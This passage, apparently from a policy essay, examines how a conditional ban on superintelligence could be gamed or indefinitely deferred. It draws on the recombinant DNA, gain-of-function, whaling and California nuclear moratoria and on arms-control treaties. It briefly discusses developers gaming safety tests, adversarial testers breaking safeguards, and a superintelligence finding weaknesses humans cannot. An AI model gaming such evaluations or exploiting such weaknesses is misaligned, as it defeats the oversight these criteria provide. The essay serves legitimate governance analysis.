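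Using several independent criteria makes gaming harder but obstruction easier. Suppose a system must pass three tests, and a developer has a 20 per cent chance of gaming each one, while opponents have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking each one. If these chances are independent, an unsafe system passes all three tests 0.8 per cent of the time, and opponents block a safe system 27 per cent of the time. As with panels of assessors, the tests are independent only if they use different kinds of evidence.

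Paid adversarial testers are useful because they search for failures a developer would rather not find. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for its public challenge. The right to build superintelligence would be worth far more, so a developer could easily offer a tester more than that to keep quiet. The prizes should be much larger, and an independent fund should pay them.

Open contests also give people who want to keep the ban an honest way to argue for it. If they break a safeguard, they produce real evidence that the system is unsafe, whereas a staged incident may mislead everyone. But human testers can find only weaknesses that humans can exploit, and a superintelligence might find others.

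If the parties fix the criteria before they see any results, they can't move the pass mark to suit a particular candidate. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial in advance for the same reason. The parties would still need a way to repair a faulty test. They could leave repairs to people who don't know how any candidate scored, and apply each repair only to later candidates.

An unsafe system could still pass precise tests before anyone notices the fault, so passing them should be necessary but not sufficient. Once a system had passed them all, the assessor would apply an open standard, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and publish the reasons for the decision. A developer who gamed the tests would still have to convince the assessor, and a government that won over the assessor could not lift the ban for a system that had failed a test. However, the assessor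 could keep refusing a safe system without breaking any rule.

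## Criteria that are never declared met

An assessor can make a conditional ban permanent by repeatedly refusing safe systems or by never giving an answer. The ban then continues because a condition is still officially unmet, and nobody has to defend it in public as they would if they openly proposed a permanent ban.

### How a ban can outlast the danger

The standard can rise as researchers approach it. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every five years, a ban with a 1 per cent threshold lasts about 22 years. If the assessor also halves the acceptable risk every ten years, the ban lasts about 43 years. If the assessor halves it every five years, the ban never ends, although the risk keeps falling. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers find new dangers and each added requirement may be reasonable.

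Criteria may also never be declared met because nobody is required to rule on them. If the law tells a commission to lift the ban once it finds that a condition holds, but sets no date for checking, the commission can simply never take up the question. Its members have a reason not to, since they would be blamed for a catastrophe after lifting the ban but probably not for the benefits lost by keeping it.

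Voting rules can have a similar effect. If lifting the ban requires three-quarters of the votes, a group with slightly more than a quarter can keep it in force indefinitely, whatever the evidence.

Finally, a ban can prevent the research needed to lift it. If the MIRI draft's limits on research halved the speed of safety work, so that the risk took ten years to halve, reaching 1 per cent would again take 43 years instead of 22. A badly written criterion could make the ban impossible to lift. For example, if it required a demonstration that a method works on superhuman systems, no one could meet it while the law forbids building such systems.

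Four earlier moratoria show how often these problems arise in practice.

| Moratorium | Condition for ending it | Assessor | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | Hazards better understood or adequately contained | Scientists, then a funding agency | 1974 to 1976 | Ended under new guidelines |
| US funding of gain-of-function research | A new federal policy | White House and funding departments | 2014 to 2017 | Ended, then suspended again in 2025 |
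| Commercial whaling | Review by 1990, later a complete management scheme | Member states, by a three-quarters vote | 1986 to now | In force, but three countries hunt |
| New nuclear plants in California | Demonstrated, federally approved waste disposal | State energy commission | 1976 to now | In force |

### Two research moratoria that ended

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop such organisms spreading.

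In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

The word "or" helped, because it let researchers meet the condition with good containment before anyone knew how dangerous the organisms were. It also helped that the assessors wanted the experiments to go ahead. That was a conflict of interest, and the lack of any known disaster doesn't show that such assessors can be trusted with a larger danger. The two-year delay was short enough that few people could call it a failure.

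The second research moratorium concerned gain-of-function experiments, here meaning work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. On 17 October 2014 the US government announced that it would stop funding some of these experiments until a broad deliberation had produced a new policy.

The condition for lifting the pause was therefore procedural. A department could lift its own pause by adopting a review mechanism that followed White House guidance, according to *History of Research Oversight Policies*, published by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The health department adopted one in December 2017, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause.

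Supporters of the gain-of-function research pause who wanted better oversight got it after three years. But a review mechanism doesn't show that an experiment is safe, and CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that some experts thought the new framework left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. The pause also delayed research that had already passed scientific review. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* reports that the review group has examined four projects under the framework, including two that had passed that review in 2013 before the pause stopped them.

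The dispute returned in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, to last until officials had written another policy. Even after a government has settled a question by writing rules, a successor that distrusts those rules can reopen it. That was possible here because the decision to end the earlier suspension was reversible, but a government that regretted lifting a ban on superintelligence might be unable to reverse its decision.

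The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill also depends on new rules, and the history of gain-of-function funding suggests that it probably would end.

### Whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the body of states that regulates whaling, voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. In its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the IWC promised to keep the decision under review on "the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effect on whale stocks and "consider" setting other limits.

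The whaling moratorium had a review date but no exit criterion, because the International Whaling Commission could consider new catch limits and then reject them. The Commission also missed the date. Its scientists took more than eight years to design a safe way to calculate catch limits, according to the Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, and used computer simulations to check that the method would not deplete a stock. By then the Antarctic had an estimated three-quarters of a million minke whales, which seemed enough to sustain modest catches.

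The International Whaling Commission accepted the method in 1994. Its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) calls this the completion of the "main scientific component" of a new scheme for managing whaling. But the resolution also barred anyone from using the method until members had agreed on inspections and observers, better survey guidelines, and arrangements to keep total catches within the limits, and had written all of this into the Commission's binding rules.

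Whaling states could reasonably complain that the standard had risen just as scientists reached it. Their opponents could reply, with good reason, that a reliable method for setting limits achieves little if whalers lie about how many whales they kill. The Commission had recently learned that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including protected species such as blue and humpback whales.

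The members never agreed on the rest of the scheme, and in 2006 they accepted that their talks had reached an impasse. That year they also voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. It had no effect, because changing the binding rules takes three-quarters of the votes. The original ban had only just met that threshold, and would have failed if two of its 25 supporters had voted against it. The same rule then made the ban almost impossible to repeal. The rule has also thwarted conservationists, whose proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short in October 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

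The moratorium is still in force. At the same October meeting, in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, but it was no longer under consideration by the last day, as *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports. Three countries hunt whales despite the moratorium. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) reports that Norway resumed whaling in 1993, Iceland in 2006 and Japan in 2019, the year it left the Commission. WAMC also wrongly claims that every whaling nation agreed to the ban. Norway formally objected and so was never bound by it. Iceland's government now plans a bill that could permanently end the country's whaling.

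Whether the forty-year delay counts as a failure depends on what the moratorium was for. Whale numbers have slowly risen, and many supporters never wanted hunting to resume. The British government, in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" and wants it to end everywhere. No estimate of whale stocks could remove that objection, so for Britain the delay is a success.

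The moratorium failed as a *conditional* ban. Under its text, the decision was supposed to be based on science about stocks, but many of the votes that kept it in force depended on a moral question that the text never mentioned. A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way, because some of its supporters think that building superintelligence is wrong however safe it is. If they hold a blocking minority, the ban will stay in force even if the safety case is perfect.

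### Nuclear power in California

California has barred new nuclear fission plants since 1976. The ban lasts until the state's energy commission finds that a demonstrated means of permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. A related provision sets a similar condition for reprocessing spent fuel. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, partly because states may regulate the economics of power plants and the eventual cost of storing the waste was unknown.

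The commission has never made the finding, according to an analysis of a recent bill by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026). Federal law required the government to begin taking spent fuel by 1998, but the repository that Congress chose, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, ran into technical and legal trouble, so the commission has had nothing to approve. In June 2026 two members of Congress from California were still complaining that their colleagues avoided the problem, according to E&E News' *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026).

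California's ban on new nuclear reactors remains in force despite repeated attempts to weaken it. One bill failed in January 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB305*, 2025). Another, by Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, would have exempted reactors with a federally licensed design, but days before an April hearing it was amended to order only a study (Davis Vanguard, 2026). The governor signed that version in September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026).

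Calderon says that in 2021 state agencies left new nuclear plants out of their models of how to reach 100 per cent zero-carbon electricity, because the plants were illegal. If so, the models did not show the legislators who could repeal the ban part of what the state lost by keeping it. The new law expressly lets agencies evaluate nuclear power despite the ban. A ban on superhuman AI should include similar permission from the start, so that officials can study what lifting it would involve.

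This ban's survival is hard to blame on the assessor, because the condition has not been met. Many supporters are also content for the ban to remain. Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) celebrates the law's fiftieth year and counts half a dozen failed attempts to get around it over the past twenty years. Others present the ban as conditional. Haakon Williams, whose group campaigned against Calderon's original bill, told Davis Vanguard that the state may lift the moratorium once there is a way to dispose of the waste.

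California can do little to meet its own condition. Congress must choose a site and a federal agency must approve it, and neither is obliged to act just because California is waiting. A repository in Finland or France would not count, however well it worked. A national AI ban could have the same weakness if it ended only when an international body certified a system as safe, because other countries might never create that body.

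The two moratoria that ended required a set of rules, which the assessors could write themselves, and those assessors mostly wanted the research to continue. The other two depended on the consent of opponents or the work of outsiders. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest a choice between conditions that are easy to meet but provide little information about the danger and more informative ones that may never be met.

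### What arms-control and environmental treaties provide

None of the treaties that Finke surveyed has an exit criterion. They provide instead for expiry or withdrawal, and most allow withdrawal only in response to extraordinary events or after a minimum period.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then open-ended | Two years, ending it for everyone | Japan ended it |
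| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first, indefinite since 1995 | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal twice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | One year, after the first four | Nobody has left |
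| START, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | Expired |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, renewable for up to five | 3 months | Renewed, then expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three | The United States left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody has left |

(Finke gives the notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty itself requires three.)

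There may be a good reason why the treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals lack exit criteria. Nobody expects research to make the weapons safe, so no research result could serve as a criterion for lifting those bans. If the ozone layer recovers, bringing back the chemicals that damaged it would undo the recovery. A ban on superintelligence is different because it rests on a danger that research might remove. These treaties are therefore a poor argument against writing exit criteria for AI, but they do show that without such criteria, states stay in a treaty, let it expire, or leave.

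International law offers little help if the drafters forget to include a way to end the ban. The parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree, which gives each of them a veto. One party can also try to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but normally only if the parties did not foresee the change. A solution to alignment would probably fail that test, since the parties would have adopted the ban to wait for one. Finke thinks the rule is more likely to apply if an outsider gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

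The Non-Proliferation Treaty did at least require its parties to meet after 25 years and choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for a fixed period. In 1995 they chose to extend it indefinitely.

### Remedies and what they risk

A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless someone renews it. It is the strongest remedy for deferral because those who want to keep the ban have to win a vote. If the whaling moratorium had needed a majority to renew it in 2006, the 33 to 32 vote suggests it would have lapsed.

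A ban with a sunset clause can lapse for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a deadlocked legislature or a trade dispute. Finke's five-year term carries this risk. Suppose a ban needs renewal every five years, each renewal has a 10 per cent chance of failing for such a reason, and the danger lasts 30 years. The ban then has a 41 per cent chance of lapsing too early (1 − 0.9⁵). Renewal every ten years would cut this to 19 per cent. A sunset clause suits rules that a government can restore after a mistake, and a ban on superintelligence may not be one of them.

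Compulsory review dates are safer because the ban stays in force unless the assessor lifts it. The review clause in the whaling text was weak because nothing happened when the Commission missed its deadline. A better clause would require the assessor to rule yes or no by a fixed date. If it failed to rule, a second panel would decide by the same standard.

Each review adds a chance of approving an unsafe system. If that chance is 2 per cent and independent for each review, annual reviews over 20 years have a 33 per cent chance of producing at least one wrong approval, compared with 8 per cent for reviews every five years. Longer intervals therefore seem better, with an earlier review only if important new evidence appears.

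Under a duty to give reasons, an assessor who refused approval would have to name the unmet criterion and describe the evidence that would satisfy it, which would make a rising standard visible. This would not have been enough in the whaling case, because the 1994 resolution listed the remaining steps, but the whaling states had no promise that completing them would be sufficient. An assessor could make that promise for a single step, such as raising a compute limit tenfold, and keep the right to add a requirement if someone discovers a new danger.

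Requiring the assessor to publish reasons for every refusal can also lead to the ban being lifted too early. An expert may have a sound doubt about a system before anyone can turn it into a test, and the assessor may then feel obliged to approve the system. Developers may also fix only the problems named in the published reasons. The assessor should therefore be able to refuse because the evidence is too weak, without having to prove that the system is dangerous.

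The last remedy is a default that changes over time. For example, lifting the ban might require seven of nine assessors' votes in the first decade, six in the second and five after that. This would gradually make it harder for a minority to block approval. If assessors independently make mistakes 20 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, the chance of approving an unsafe system would rise from 0.03 per cent to 2 per cent.

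The larger objection to lowering the threshold over time is that the passage of time is not evidence of safety. A state that wants to lift the ban could stall until the threshold drops instead of paying for better research. It would be safer to change who decides over time, for example by replacing the whole panel every ten years, and keep the standard of evidence the same.

Compulsory rulings and published reasons look like the best of these remedies for a ban on superintelligence, because neither lifts the ban when people fail to act. But a minority determined to vote no can always find a reason. Only a lower voting threshold can overcome such a minority, and it should be in the text from the beginning, when nobody knows which side it will help.

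### When deferral is acceptable

A criterion that nobody declares met may simply be unmet. If the danger remains after fifty years, the parties are right to have kept refusing, and the length of the ban is not a reason to end it. Adding requirements can also be correct, as the discovery of Soviet under-reporting showed. A wrongly extended ban does real harm, but the parties can still lift it later.

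The assessor's reasons are a better guide to whether a delay is legitimate than its length. The delay is probably legitimate if the assessor can still say what evidence would end the ban, and its objections still concern the danger that led the parties to adopt the ban. If the assessor replaces each answered objection with an unrelated one, the ban has become permanent in practice, and its supporters should have to argue openly for a permanent ban.

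The case against indefinite deferral is strongest when the ban depends on consent, because states that accept a temporary sacrifice may leave once they stop believing it is temporary. Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission did limited damage, because its demand for whale meat had already fallen from around 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to roughly 5,000 tons now, and its government capped the 2026 commercial catch at 412 whales. Demand for superhuman AI would probably grow during a ban, while the computation needed to build it fell. A single departure could then cause the catastrophe that the ban was meant to prevent.

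Yudkowsky and Soares, among the strongest supporters of a ban, accept part of this argument. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, they warn that a rogue actor might eventually get round any ban. They guess that holding humanity at its present level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities".

A believable exit can therefore make a ban safer as well as shorter. Suppose that a major state has a 3 per cent chance of leaving in any year if it thinks the ban will never end, and a 1 per cent chance if it expects a fair ruling every five years. Over 20 years, the chance of a departure falls from 46 to 18 per cent. If both failures are equally bad, this 28-point reduction outweighs the 8 per cent chance that the reviews add of wrongly lifting the ban. But if the reviews did not make states less likely to leave, the parties would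 be accepting that risk only to avoid needless delay.
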